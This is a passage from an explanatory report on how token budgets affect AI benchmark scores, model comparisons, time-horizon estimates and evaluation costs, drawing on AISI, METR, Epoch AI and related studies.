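For each main benchmark, McFadyen and colleagues compared the average score at the usual published budget with the score at their own cap. Where published budgets vary, they used the highest. The caps exceed the usual budgets by very different factors, so the last column below shows the gain per tenfold increase in budget, which is the gain divided by $\log_{10}(\text{cap}/\text{usual budget})$.

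| Benchmark | Tasks | Usual budget (tokens) | Study's cap (tokens) | Gain in points | Gain per tenfold increase |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath | 12 | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 | 11.7 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 100 | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 | 6.3 |
| Terminal-Bench | 86 | 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 | 9.2 |
| SWE-Bench Pro | 100 | 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 | 1.0 |
| HealthBench | 100 | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 | 0.1 |

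Terminal-Bench scores rose 1.3 points with a cap only 37% above the usual budget. Over that range, they rose almost as steeply as scores on FrontierMath. HealthBench scores rose only 0.3 points, even though models had 625 times the usual budget.

The two large gains are uncertain. McFadyen and colleagues report gains of 11.7 ± 11.0 points on FrontierMath and 11.9 ± 10.4 points on Humanity's Last Exam. They used 12 FrontierMath tasks, so each is worth 8.3 points and the average gain is about one and a half tasks. Those 12 come from the benchmark's public problems, which the newer models may have seen in training.

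### Why AISI also reports a gain of 25%

In its July 2026 summary of this research, AISI reports that raising the budget from 1 million to 10 million tokens improved performance on the software benchmarks Terminal-Bench and SWE-Bench Pro by about 25%. This seems to contradict the gains of 1.3 and 0.3 points in the table.

The two comparisons start from different token budgets. Published evaluations allow roughly 0.9 million to 7.3 million tokens on Terminal-Bench and roughly 0.5 million to 16 million on SWE-Bench Pro. The summary's comparison starts near the bottom of these ranges, and the paper's starts at the top. On SWE-Bench Pro, the summary's comparison ends at a smaller budget than the paper's starts with. Both results can be correct if scores rise steeply over the first several million tokens and slowly after that.

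The summary doesn't make clear whether 25% means percentage points or a relative increase. Models solved about two-thirds of the tasks on both benchmarks at the study's caps, so at 1 million tokens they would have solved roughly 40% on the first reading and 53% on the second. On either reading, an evaluator who stops at 1 million tokens misses many of the tasks the models can solve, though stopping at 16 million on SWE-Bench Pro misses very few.

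### Where the curves flatten

McFadyen and colleagues also found that all six models were still improving on Terminal-Bench at the cap of 10 million tokens, and all ten were still improving on the capture-the-flag challenges at the cap of 50 million. On HealthBench, all six models' scores had levelled off within the usual 16,000 tokens.

The other benchmarks gave mixed results. On FrontierMath, the two oldest models levelled off early, while the later ones generally kept improving. On Humanity's Last Exam, no model levelled off before the usual 64,000 tokens. Without feedback, five of the six levelled off before the cap of 5 million tokens, and Opus 4.6 was still improving when it reached the cap.

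Sonnet 4.5 and Anthropic's Mythos Preview both plateaued on The Last Ones, probably for different reasons. Sonnet 4.5, the oldest of the five models, seems to have reached steps it could not do, while Mythos Preview, the newest, had already completed most of the attack.

A plateau in this study doesn't always mean that more tokens would be useless. Most of the runs without feedback ended when the model kept repeating an answer, so some of the curves may have flattened only because models stopped producing new ideas. A different prompt or scaffold could change that. But *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds*, from MIRI, a research institute concerned with AI risk, also found that performance levelled off past some number of tokens for models from every release period it examined. It estimated that a developer who trains a model with a tenth of the compute needs about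 25 times as much inference compute to compensate.

### What repeated answers and feedback add

Allowing more than one answer raised scores on all five main benchmarks. This table shows the gain from a model's first submission to its best one:

| Benchmark | Gain without feedback | Gain with feedback |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath | 5.3 points | 7.5 points |
| Terminal-Bench | 8.4 points | 12.4 points |
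| HealthBench | 12.7 points | 15.7 points |
| SWE-Bench Pro | 12.7 points | 16.0 points |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 9.3 points | 25.2 points |

McFadyen and colleagues compared results with and without feedback task by task. Feedback clearly raised the chance of eventual success only on Humanity's Last Exam and SWE-Bench Pro, and the effect was much larger on Humanity's Last Exam. A model with no tools can do little to test its answer to a question about, say, classical philology. If the software marks the answer wrong, the model can try its next candidate, and models kept gaining over 12 or 13 submissions. On Terminal-Bench, where an agent can see what its commands do, feedback mostly helped it succeed sooner. Models made 90% of their gain within 5 submissions with feedback and within 14 without it.

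Someone who asks a model a question because nobody knows the answer cannot provide this kind of feedback. For that user, the relevant gain on Humanity's Last Exam from a larger budget is the 8.3 points measured without feedback, rather than the 15.5 measured with it. Even 8.3 points overstates the gain, because the study scores each run by its best submission. Counting only the first or last submission lowers results most on HealthBench, where models often reached a good answer and then made it worse. In a small pilot, having a second model choose among the submissions recovered much of the lost score on some benchmarks.

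HealthBench scores rose about 14 points with repeated answers but only 0.3 with extra tokens. These figures are on different scales, because the first is based on whether an answer scores above 0.38, while the second is based on the average score. Most of the gain from repeated answers also came within the first three, which may have largely fit within the usual token budget.

### One long run against ten short ones

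McFadyen and colleagues used the same runs to estimate what happens when an evaluator splits a fixed budget among ten separate attempts and counts a task as solved if any of them succeeds.

| Benchmark | One run with the whole budget | Ten runs with a tenth each | Total budget at which ten runs overtake one |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath | 62.5% | 65.3% | 9–10 million |
| Terminal-Bench | 65.7% | 72.0% | 5–10 million |
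| SWE-Bench Pro | 67.3% | 70.1% | 23–30 million |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 41.7% | 60.6% | about 219,000 |
| HealthBench | 50.1% | 78.4% | about 23,000 |

On the benchmarks with tools, splitting a token budget across ten runs beats spending it all on one only when each run still gets a fairly large amount: 0.5–1 million tokens on Terminal-Bench, about 1 million on FrontierMath and 2.3–3 million on SWE-Bench Pro. Each run needs that many because the agent has to explore, build something and repair it. A question with a short answer needs far fewer tokens. The newest models gained the least from splitting the budget, and some did worse.

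The ten-run scores apply in practice only if somebody can recognise the successful attempt. HealthBench's grading model also makes its ten-run score less reliable. McFadyen and colleagues checked the grader against two stronger models and found that it scored 17% of answers more than 0.20 too high and 18% more than 0.20 too low. They argue that these errors cancel out, which is true of an average but not when one high score out of ten is enough to count as a success. If the errors were independent, ten attempts would include at least one inflated score about 84% of the time ($1 - 0.83^{10}$). The errors tend to fall on the same tasks, so the real effect is smaller, but some of the 28-point gain probably comes from inflated scores. The grader for Humanity's Last Exam was much more reliable, accepting only 1 of 2,186 wrong answers, so that benchmark's 19-point gain is sound.

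*When Agents Slow Down* (2026) tested four agent systems on four benchmarks with budgets from 100,000 to 100 million tokens. Solutions improved across the whole range, but the gains shrank. Past some point, extending a run no longer improved solutions faster than a series of independent attempts would.

### Cyberattacks and whole programs

The clearest gains from very large budgets are in cybersecurity. In March 2026, AISI and the testing firm Irregular each ran part of their private task sets with far more compute than usual (50 million tokens per run at AISI and 1,000 turns at Irregular). AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* reports that models solved about 8% of AISI's tasks only when the budget rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens.

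AISI found that each doubling of the token budget added roughly the same number of percentage points to the success rate. As an illustration, it suggests that a model with a 5% success rate at 2 million tokens might reach 30% at 50 million, which works out to a little over 5 points per doubling. The samples were large enough to show the trend but too small to give precise success rates. AISI says that before late 2025, extra budget rarely changed results because models lost track of their work or could not recover from mistakes.

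Epoch AI's *MirrorCode* describes the MirrorCode benchmark, built with METR, as a test of the largest software project that AI can complete alone. The agent must rebuild an existing program without seeing its source code. It can run the original, read the documentation and test its own version against visible examples without limit. To succeed, the new program must produce exactly the right output on every test, including the hidden ones, which make up 34% of the tests on average. The original experiments allowed 1 billion tokens per attempt on all but the largest programs, and Epoch AI's leaderboard now allows 10 billion.

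Claude Opus 4.7 took 14 hours to rebuild gotree, a biology toolkit with about 16,000 lines of code, a job that Epoch AI estimates would take a human engineer 2 to 17 weeks. The best AI versions failed one of 2,001 tests. According to The Decoder's *An AI model programmed nonstop for 19 days*, Opus 4.7 solved 56% of the tasks, GPT-5.5 solved 44% and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview solved 32%. In *Import AI 466*, Clark (2026) quotes the finding that 17 of the 25 programs had at least one perfect run and four more came within 1% of perfect.

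These results show what agents can do with a huge budget, but not how many points the budget added, because the solve rate was measured at only one budget. The models had probably also seen some of the original programs in training, although they rebuilt several that showed no sign of memorisation and failed to rebuild some that did. The task also suits agents unusually well. A reader who commented on Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) objected that most of the programs break down into many small, standard functions, and that the agent can check the original program whenever it is unsure what a function should do.

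A big compute budget also means something different on MirrorCode than on an exam question. The forum post *Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"* gives two reasons to expect token use to grow. The first is that larger jobs take more work for people and models alike, and the model's cost stays at about the same fraction of the human cost. The second is that once a job is near the limit of the model's ability, raising the chance of success a little takes more and more extra compute. AISI's data fit the first reason. Across 211 software tasks and 78 cybersecurity tasks, the fewest tokens any agent needed rose roughly in line with human working time, with a task twice as long taking between 1.6 and 2 times as many tokens. A token cap that is too low for the length of the task therefore causes failures that have little to do with ability.

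### When longer reasoning lowers the score

Other researchers have found that extra compute can do harm. In *When More Thinking Hurts*, Zhou, Ling and colleagues (2026) controlled how long two open models, DeepSeek-R1-32B and s1-32B, reasoned. If a model was about to stop before using its budget, they inserted "Wait" to keep it going, and when the budget ran out they forced it to answer. They tested 32 budgets from 500 to 16,000 reasoning tokens on 60 AIME mathematics problems and 198 graduate-level science questions (GPQA Diamond).

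| Reasoning tokens | R1 on AIME | s1 on AIME | R1 on science questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 37.8% | 33.2% | 41.4% |
| 4,000 | 46.5% | 41.8% | 48.2% |
| 8,000 | 53.8% | 47.1% | 54.8% |
| 12,000 | 55.8% | 47.6% | 54.9% |
| 16,000 | 54.9% | 45.8% | 53.1% |

R1's score on the science questions peaked at 55.6% with 10,000 tokens. On another set of mathematics problems, the best budget rose from about 1,000 tokens at the easiest level to 7,500 at the hardest. Zhou and colleagues call the decline after the peak overthinking. In one of their examples, R1 correctly counted 220 arrangements, then changed its answer to 198 to correct for supposed overcounting.

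The diminishing returns in this table are convincing, but the drops in score are small. R1's fall of 0.9 points on AIME is about half of one problem out of 60, and its fall on the science questions is about five questions out of 198. The paper's more dramatic evidence, a count of answers that changed between budgets, doesn't match its scores. From 8,000 tokens upwards, it lists 61 changes from right to wrong on AIME and 43 from wrong to right. A net loss of 18 correct answers on 60 problems would have cut accuracy by 30 points, but R1's accuracy rose by about 1 point over the same range.

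Zhou and colleagues also looked at runs in which R1 reasoned for more than 8,000 tokens without being made to, and found that the longest runs were the least accurate. Since models write more when a problem is hard, this doesn't show that the extra reasoning caused the errors.

Longer answers seem to lower scores more when a task needs little reasoning. *On Test-Time Scaling for Vision-Language Models* (2026) found that larger budgets did not raise scores, and sometimes lowered them, on questions about what a photograph shows. Models that wrote at length were more likely to end up describing things that weren't there.

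All of these budgets are much smaller than those used to test agents. The largest in the overthinking study was 16,000 tokens, the same amount AISI let its models use for reasoning in a single call. The models also had no tools. The study is therefore good evidence about how long a small model should think before answering an exam question, but it tells us little about an agent that can run its code and see it fail.

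### Finding a right answer and choosing it

In *How Much Can Language Models Gain from Test-Time Computation?*, Yang, Li and colleagues (2026) examined where extra compute is wasted. In October 2026 they tested five low-cost models on 350 tasks: 60 mathematics problems, 100 programming problems, 160 tasks in simulated office and phone apps, and 30 Terminal-Bench tasks. They compared answering once with several methods that used up to two or four times as many tokens.

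On programming problems, writing two programs and keeping the one that passed more of the sample tests raised the average score by 6.2 points. Counting each model's result on each problem separately, 31 failures became successes and no success became a failure. With a larger compute allowance, each model wrote three programs and selected the one it rated best, and the average score fell by 8.6 points.

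Yang and colleagues explain the difference by splitting the chance of success in two. If $O$ means that at least one candidate is right and $S$ means that the submitted answer is right, then

$$P(S) = P(O) \times P(S \mid O)$$

At least one of the three programs was correct in 457 of 500 cases, so $P(O)$ was 91%. The models acting as judges submitted a correct program in only 376 of those 457 cases (82%). When the researchers went back and used the sample tests to choose among the same programs, they picked a correct one in 453 (99%).

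Many of these losses occurred because the judge returned no usable choice, which the rules counted as a failure. Keeping the first program in those cases turned the 8.6-point loss into a 3.6-point gain. Reporting only the original result would have made extra compute appear to harm programming performance, when the main fault was in how the scaffold handled these cases.

Math problems come with no sample tests, and on them the self-judging method raised scores by 4.0 points, with a 95% interval from 0.3 to 7.7. On the app tasks, where models act as agents, drafting several plans and choosing one lowered the average score by more than 4 points. For two of the five models, most attempts failed because of missing plans or badly formatted choices, so those two models' results show little about the value of planning. A firmer result is that DeepSeek V4.1 Flash completed 55 of the 160 app tasks,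 instead of 78, when it stopped to review its own work every two steps. Unlike a programmer with a bad draft, an agent can't discard an attempt in which it has already sent the wrong message or deleted the wrong file.

### Why the results differ

Whether the model can check its own work is the best single explanation for how much extra compute helps on a task. AISI finds the largest gains in code, cybersecurity and mathematics, where an agent can run a program, try an exploit or test a formula on small cases. This is consistent with a survey cited in *Thinking Costs Tokens* (2026), which found that models often make their answers worse when they revise them without outside evidence.

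Yang and colleagues give a formula that shows why this matters. Let $p$ be the share of first answers that are right, $r$ the share of wrong answers that revision repairs, and $d$ the share of right answers that it spoils. Revision changes the score by

$$\Delta = (1-p)\,r - p\,d$$

which is positive only when $p < r/(r+d)$. If a model repairs 20% of its wrong answers and spoils 5% of its right ones, revising helps as long as it starts below 80%. If it repairs and spoils 10% each, revising hurts as soon as it starts above 50%. A reliable check brings $d$ close to zero, and then revision can hardly do harm. This would also explain why easy problems suffer first from overthinking, since the model has more right answers to lose.

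Checking doesn't fully explain the gains from extra compute. On HealthBench, the main exception, models received a score after every answer but gained only 0.5 points from the larger budget. The score showed how many points they had earned but not which items on the physicians' checklist they had missed, so they had little information about what to fix. They may also have lacked the necessary medical knowledge, which they couldn't gain by rereading their own answers.

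Benchmarks differ in subject, difficulty, length and tools, so comparing them can't settle the matter by itself. Experiments that change only one thing give better evidence. AISI gave the same models the same questions with and without feedback, and Yang and colleagues used different methods to choose among the same programs. In both cases, extra compute helped much more when there was a trustworthy signal of correctness.

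Even on tasks that suit long work, some agents have problems besides a lack of compute. *Agent in a Bottle* (2026) asked agents to build a cheap tool that could do a job their underlying model already did well, then repeated the runs without stopping agents that went over budget. On one task, where 0.5 is guesswork and 1 is perfect, Opus 5's score rose from 0.713 to 0.929, higher than the model scored by itself. Most of the other agents' tools still scored lower than the agents' own models, and some agents had produced poor tools without running out of tokens.

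## How the budget affects model comparisons and measured progress

Newer models tend to gain more from a large token budget than older ones, so a low cap shrinks the measured gap between them as well as lowering their scores. If the cap took the same number of points off every model, the ranking and the measured rate of progress would still be correct.

On AISI and Irregular's cybersecurity tasks, older and newer models both did better with more compute, but AISI reports that the newer ones gained more and could make use of 10 to 50 times as many tokens as evaluations usually allow. MIRI found that the largest budget models could use productively grew over time, while the gain per token followed no consistent trend. The two results are compatible if newer models gain about as much per token as older ones but keep improving at larger budgets.

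Changing the token budget sometimes reverses the ranking of models. In *Are the Costs of AI Agents Also Rising Exponentially?*, the philosopher Toby Ord points to a METR chart on which OpenAI's o1 does better than o3 and GPT-5 at small budgets, although both later models are stronger overall. METR warns that differences in scaffolds and in the companies' interfaces can make direct comparisons of token use misleading, so the chart can't reliably show the exact budget at which the later models overtake o1.

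The newest models gain the least from splitting a token budget among several runs. On FrontierMath, GPT-5.2, GPT-5.4 and Opus 4.6 all scored lower when McFadyen and colleagues split the budget among ten runs. An evaluator who uses many short runs will therefore tend to measure a smaller gap between model generations than one who uses a single long run.

Evaluators can't tell whether a token cap distorted a comparison just by counting how often each model hit it. In *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains*, Model F ran out of tokens on only 19% of its failed Cybench tasks, far less often than Model E. But larger budgets barely helped Model E, so a higher cap would not have changed the comparison much.

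### Reach, reliability and efficiency

A newer model can beat an older one by solving tasks that the older one can't, by solving the same tasks more consistently, or by using fewer tokens. McFadyen and colleagues measured these separately:

- **Reach** is the share of tasks that a model solves in at least two separate runs. (A single success might be luck.)
- **Reliability** is the share of runs that succeed, counting only the tasks within the model's reach.
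- **Efficiency** is how few output tokens the model needs to solve a task within its reach.

They then estimated how each one changed across model generations, accounting for task difficulty. The analysis covers their five main benchmarks and AISI's capture-the-flag challenges.

| Benchmark | Reach | Reliability | Tokens needed per solved task |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath | up | up | no clear change |
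| Capture-the-flag | up | up | down |
| Terminal-Bench | up | up | down |
| SWE-Bench Pro | up | up | down |
| Humanity's Last Exam | up | up | no clear change |
| HealthBench | up | no clear change | down |

Reach improved on all six benchmarks, with the largest gains on FrontierMath and the capture-the-flag challenges. On those two and Terminal-Bench, the gains came mostly from the harder tasks. Reliability improved on five benchmarks and efficiency on four.

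Differences in which tasks each model solves could distort the efficiency result, because harder tasks take more tokens. Suppose an older model solves only easy tasks, using 1 million tokens on each. A newer model solves those with 800,000 tokens each and also solves hard tasks with 5 million each. The newer model is more efficient on every task that both solve, but it can still average more tokens per solved task. McFadyen and colleagues therefore repeated the analysis using only the tasks that every model could solve, and the efficiency results were similar.

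Efficiency gains show up even under a low token cap, because a model that needs fewer tokens finishes more of its runs. A new ability to solve hard tasks often doesn't show up, so an evaluator who keeps the cap low can miss much of this improvement, which is the one McFadyen and colleagues found most consistently.

Newer models do better on average, but AISI says they do worse than their predecessors on roughly 10–30% of tasks, depending on the benchmark. The large gain in reach on FrontierMath is based on only 12 tasks.

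### Why a cap cuts off the longest tasks first

The link that AISI found between human working time and the fewest tokens any agent needed follows a power law. If $h$ is the human time and $k$ the number of tokens, then

$$k = c\,h^{a}$$

where $c$ is a constant and $a$ is between about 0.7 and 1.0. A task ten times as long takes $10^{0.7} \approx 5$ times as many tokens at the low end of that range and ten times as many at the high end. If a one-hour task needs 1 million tokens, the formula gives:

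| Human time | Tokens if $a = 0.7$ | Tokens if $a = 1.0$ |
|---|---|---|
| 6 minutes | 0.2 million | 0.1 million |
| 1 hour | 1 million | 1 million |
| 10 hours | 5 million | 10 million |
| 100 hours | 25 million | 100 million |

With a cap of 2.5 million tokens, an agent gets a full attempt at a one-hour task but has to stop partway through a ten-hour one. A model that could handle 3-hour tasks and another that could handle 30-hour tasks would look almost equally capable, because the cap stops both at around 3 hours. The Last Ones, AISI's simulated network attack, would take a human expert roughly 20 hours, and no model that AISI tested completed it with fewer than 30 million tokens.

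The law describes a general trend, and individual tasks can differ widely from it. *How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?* (2026) found only a modest correlation between experts' ratings of how long coding tasks would take a human engineer and the tokens agents used on them (a rank correlation of 0.32, where 1 would be perfect agreement). About 7% of the tasks rated under 15 minutes took more tokens than the average task rated over an hour. The study covered a narrower range of task lengths than AISI's and wasn't limited to the successful runs that used the fewest tokens, so one would expect a weaker correlation. Still, the results show that human time is a poor guide to the budget for any one task.

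Extending the law to much longer tasks is also risky. AISI's rule of thumb is that an agent uses millions of tokens on an hour-long task and billions on a week-long one, about a thousand times as many. The fitted exponents imply that a 40-hour week of work takes only 13 to 40 times as many tokens as an hour-long task.

### Time horizons at different budgets

Evaluators often summarise progress with a time horizon, which is the length of task, measured in human working time, that a model completes at a given success rate, such as 50% or 80%. They estimate it by fitting a curve of success probability against task length and finding where the curve crosses that rate. If a compute cap makes the model fail the longest tasks, the curve drops too early and the estimated horizon is too short.

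The token budget has a large effect on results in AISI's cybersecurity tasks. At the frontier, raising it from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens increases the 80% horizon from roughly 2 hours to 14. The same change raised another recent model's horizon from about 40 minutes to 4 hours. Lyptus Research found a similar effect in separate work. The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find* reports that GPT-5.3 Codex's 50% horizon rose from 3.1 to 10.5 hours when its budget increased from 2 million to 10 million tokens.

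Tokens are only part of what limits the horizon. Under the power law, a budget 20 times as large should cover tasks 20 to 70 times as long, but AISI's frontier horizon grew only sevenfold. Models presumably fail many of the longer tasks for reasons other than running out of tokens.

The budget also changes how fast progress appears to be. For models released over the year before AISI's July 2026 analysis, the horizon trend is about 60% steeper at 50 million tokens than at 2.5 million. AISI had earlier estimated that horizons were doubling every 4.7 months at the lower budget. A trend 60% steeper would double every 2.9 months, so horizons would grow about 17-fold in a year instead of 6-fold. This is only an illustration, because the 4.7-month estimate covers a longer period. For comparison, when METR changed the tasks behind its software horizons in January 2026, its estimate of the doubling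 time since 2023 fell from 165 to 131 days, which makes that trend about 26% steeper.

AISI nevertheless keeps the 2.5-million cap for its regular tracking, because the fitted curve has to fall below 80% somewhere, and without the cap the models solve too many tasks for that to happen. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that even with the cap, Mythos Preview solved all six tasks of eight hours or more on every attempt. GPT-5.5 did the same on five of them, and on the sixth once AISI removed the cap.

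The 14-hour figure is less reliable than the 2-hour one. The longest task in AISI's suite takes 12 hours, so the 14-hour estimate depends on the shape of the fitted curve beyond the tasks the models attempted. The finding that horizons are much longer at 50 million tokens is well supported, but the exact length is uncertain.

METR deals with the problem differently, by giving agents enough tokens to reach a plateau. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), which introduced METR's time horizon, every model did better with more tokens, but most levelled off far below their token limits. METR later gave GPT-5.1-Codex-Max 32 million tokens per attempt, the most it had used up to then, and saw only modest gains beyond 5 million. In METR's *Measuring time horizon using Claude Code and Codex* (2026), Opus 4.5 did not clearly level off with 8 million tokens in the Claude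 Code scaffold, so METR repeated the measurement with 32 million and found that the horizon barely changed.

METR's curves can look flatter than they should because METR counts every unfinished run as a failure, and some agents submit their answer only after a reminder that they are almost out of tokens. Ord notes that such an agent must have been making progress while the curve looked flat. The rerun of Opus 4.5 is better evidence, because it tested a larger budget directly.

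The budget seems to have mattered much less for METR's software tasks than for AISI's cybersecurity tasks, at least with models from 2025. Later models may be different, but METR, like AISI, lacks tasks hard enough to measure the best ones well. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. METR's high budget avoids understating what models can do, but it also means METR runs out of hard enough tasks sooner. AISI's low cap keeps the trend measurable for longer, but it understates what every model can do.

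### Whether rising spending explains the progress

In December 2025, Ord raised the possibility that if models reach longer horizons only by using more compute, some of the measured progress may be too expensive to be practical. He proposed dividing a model's cost on a task at its 50% horizon by the time the task takes a human, which gives an hourly cost that can be compared with a wage.

METR's published totals don't give this figure directly, because METR deliberately overspends to make sure each model has reached its plateau. Ord worked instead from a METR chart of horizon against cost. Both axes are logarithmic, so every straight line with a slope of 1 represents a constant hourly cost. He marked two points on each model's curve:

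- At the **sweet spot**, the model is at its cheapest per hour of human work. Beyond this point, doubling the spending less than doubles the horizon.
- At the **saturation point**, the slope has fallen to a tenth of its value at the sweet spot, so 10% more spending lengthens the horizon by only 1%.

The human engineers on the chart cost about $120 an hour. At their sweet spots, the models cost between 40 cents an hour, for Grok 4 and Claude Sonnet 3.5, and $40 an hour, for o3. Hourly costs rose sharply near the plateau. GPT-5 cost about $13 an hour on 45-minute tasks and $120 an hour on two-hour tasks, or roughly $10 and $240 per task. The longer task takes a human less than three times as long but cost nearly 25 times as much with GPT-5. At its full horizon of 1.5 hours, o3 cost $350 an hour, almost three times the human rate.

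Models with longer horizons also tended to have higher hourly costs, at both points on the curve. Ord calls this moderate evidence that the hourly cost of frontier performance is rising exponentially, and concludes that an unsustainable rise in compute explains part of METR's trend. *When Agents Slow Down* found a similar contrast between agents and people, with past human contestants continuing to improve at an increasing rate where the agents' gains shrank.

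Ord acknowledges that his data are limited. His chart shows only a selection of models, and he compared hourly cost with horizon instead of release date. Grok 4 came out about a year after Sonnet 3.5 and can do much longer tasks, but has the same hourly cost at its sweet spot. The most expensive models were OpenAI's, and METR may have overestimated their prices. If those prices were several times too high, the link between horizon and hourly cost would be weaker.

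Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, disputes Ord's conclusion in *Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"*. Its argument rests on the distinction between larger tasks, which cost more with human workers too, and heavier spending per task. Only a rise in cost relative to human cost would show that progress depends on heavier spending. An invented example shows the difference, with human work at $120 an hour:

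| | Longest task | Human cost | Model's cost | Share of human cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Older model | 1 hour | $120 | $6 | 5% |
| New model that does larger tasks | 8 hours | $960 | $48 | 5% |
| New model that spends more per task | 8 hours | $960 | $480 | 50% |

Both new models have a horizon of 8 hours, and both cost far more per task than the old one. The $48 model is as cheap relative to human labour as its predecessor, and developers could repeat that kind of progress many times. The $480 model has lost most of that cost advantage. If its cost relative to human labour doubled once more, it would cost as much as the human.

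Ord's hourly cost already accounts for task length, so he and Redwood largely agree on what to measure, but they differ on where along the curve to measure it. Ord emphasises costs near the plateau, where every model is expensive because extra spending barely helps. Redwood would fix the model's cost as a share of the human cost and compare the length of task each model can do. On Ord's figures, GPT-5 can do 45-minute tasks at about 11% of the human cost. If its successor could do three-hour tasks at 11%, none of that gain would come from spending a larger share of the human cost, however expensive the successor was at its own plateau.

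Redwood suspects that most progress in 2025 came from extending the range of tasks for which models' costs stay proportional to human costs. It allows for exceptions, such as the gold-medal results at the International Mathematical Olympiad, which probably used much more compute relative to human cost. The charts in the post use made-up data, so they illustrate what to look for but aren't evidence that it happened.

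AISI's power law gives Redwood some support, but it is based on the smallest budget with which any agent succeeded, so it shows how small a budget can be enough, not how much a typical frontier model uses.

Results at a fixed budget measure progress more directly. On The Last Ones, AISI found that the average number of steps completed with 10 million tokens rose from 1.7 for GPT-4o in August 2024 to 9.8 for Opus 4.6 in February 2026. Raising the budget from 10 million to 100 million tokens improved results by at most 59%. Most of the progress over those 18 months therefore came without any increase in tokens, though a token from one model may cost more than a token from another.

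Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025), in *The Price of Progress*, tested the question in dollars, using prices from April 2024 to November 2025. They estimated how fast scores rose over time, then repeated the estimate with the cost of running the benchmark held fixed:

$$\text{logit}(\text{score}) = \alpha + \beta\, t + \gamma \log(\text{cost})$$

Here $t$ is time and $\beta$ is the rate of progress at a given cost. (The logit stretches the scale near 0% and 100%, where scores can't move much.) These are the results for models that no earlier model had beaten on both score and price:

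| Benchmark | Progress ignoring cost | Progress at fixed cost | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond (science questions) | 1.30 | 0.68 | 48% |
| SWE-bench Verified (software repairs) | 1.10 | 0.89 | 19% |
| AIME (mathematics) | 2.60 | 2.20 | 15% |

Benchmark questions stay the same size, so larger tasks can't explain the higher spending. By Redwood's definition, higher spending was associated with about half of the progress on GPQA Diamond but mattered much less on the other two benchmarks. The software figures rest on only 13 data points and are very uncertain. Adjusting for cost did not change the trend among the seven record-setting results on GPQA Diamond, but seven points are too few to separate the effect of cost from that of time.

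Gundlach and colleagues also found that the cost of running the best model of the day on these benchmarks rose 3-fold to 18-fold a year, while the cost of reaching a given score fell 5-fold to 10-fold. Ord's worry is about the rising cost of running the best models. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) responds that Ord looked only at models that were the best available when they came out, and it points to the falling cost of reaching a given score. Reaching about 27% on FrontierMath took 43 million output tokens with o4-mini in April 2025 and 5 million with GPT-5.2 that December. The later model's tokens were more expensive, but the total cost still fell by about two-thirds in eight months.

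If costs keep falling 5-fold to 10-fold a year, high prices at the frontier will delay the practical use of a new ability but not prevent it. The cost of o3 would drop from $350 an hour to below the human rate of $120 in about six to eight months. An ability that initially costs ten times as much as human labour would fall to the human cost in 12 to 17 months. Epoch AI cautions that the decline may slow. It also cautions that benchmarks may exaggerate the decline, because small models trained to imitate larger ones do better on benchmarks than in other work.

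## What large-budget testing costs

Falling prices help evaluators less than they help users. A user can wait a year and get the same ability for a fraction of the price, but an evaluator usually has to test the newest model soon after it comes out, and pays for failed runs as well as successful ones.

### Pricing the example

The cost of an evaluation is

$$\text{cost} = n \times r \times m \times k \times p + G + H + L$$

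where $n$ is the number of tasks, $r$ the number of runs at each task, $m$ the number of models, $k$ the average number of tokens per run and $p$ the price per token. $G$ is the cost of grading, $H$ the cost of the machines the agents work on, and $L$ the cost of staff.

The token cap affects the model bill only through $k$. The invented model from earlier sections shows by how much. Assume that a run stops when it succeeds and that a failed run uses its whole budget, which gives the most that each cap can cost:

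| Tasks | Tokens with a 1-million cap | Tokens with a 10-million cap |
|---|---|---|
| 40 solved within 0.1 million | 4 million | 4 million |
| 15 solved within 1 million | 15 million | 15 million |
| 10 solved within 10 million | 10 million (all cut off) | 100 million |
| 35 never solved | 35 million | 350 million |
| **Total** | **64 million** | **469 million** |

The higher cap costs up to seven times as much and adds ten points to the score. Three-quarters of the money goes to tasks the model never solves.

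Real prices per token are hard to apply because providers discount the text that agents reread. The table below assumes that 95% of the tokens are text the provider has already stored, 4% are new input and 1% are output. Prices for four of the models come from *TraceBench* (2026), a benchmark on finding the causes of faults in data, and the price for GPT-6 Astra comes from Artificial Analysis (2026). The table leaves out any extra charge for storing text.

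| Model | Average price per million tokens | 1-million cap | 10-million cap |
|---|---|---|---|
| MiniMax M2.7 | $0.08 | $5 | $38 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | $0.39 | $25 | $183 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | $0.93 | $59 | $434 |
| GPT-5.5 | $0.98 | $62 | $457 |
| GPT-6 Astra | $1.85 | $118 | $868 |

The assumed mix seems about right for long runs. *AI “Watershed Moment” or expensive pen tester?* (Bowley, 2026) cites an AISI paper in which a 100-million-token run with Opus 4.6 cost about $80, or 80 cents per million tokens.

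These bills cover one run per task with one model. McFadyen and colleagues tested six models five times on each task in each condition. At $1 per million tokens, doing the same with the invented benchmark would cost $1,920 with the lower cap and $14,070 with the higher one.

### What evaluators have paid

Some of the most recent published testing costs come from *WebArena-Pro* (2026), which tests agents on websites, and *Video2World* (2026), in which agents turn videos into interactive simulations. The table lists them with older costs, including several that Hugging Face collected.

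| Evaluation | What the bill covers | Bill | Average per attempt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Holistic Agent Leaderboard (HAL) | 21,730 runs, nine models | about $40,000 | $1.84 |
| *Video2World* | 222 tasks, nine agents | about $9,700 | $4.90 |
| PaperBench | 20 papers, one agent | about $9,500 | $475 |
| GAIA (questions that need web research) | 165 tasks, HAL's most expensive agent | $2,829 | $17 |
| MirrorCode | one run at one of the largest programs | $2,600 | $2,600 |
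| SWE-bench Multimodal (software repairs) | 517 tasks, one agent | $641 to $2,270 | $1.20 to $4.40 |
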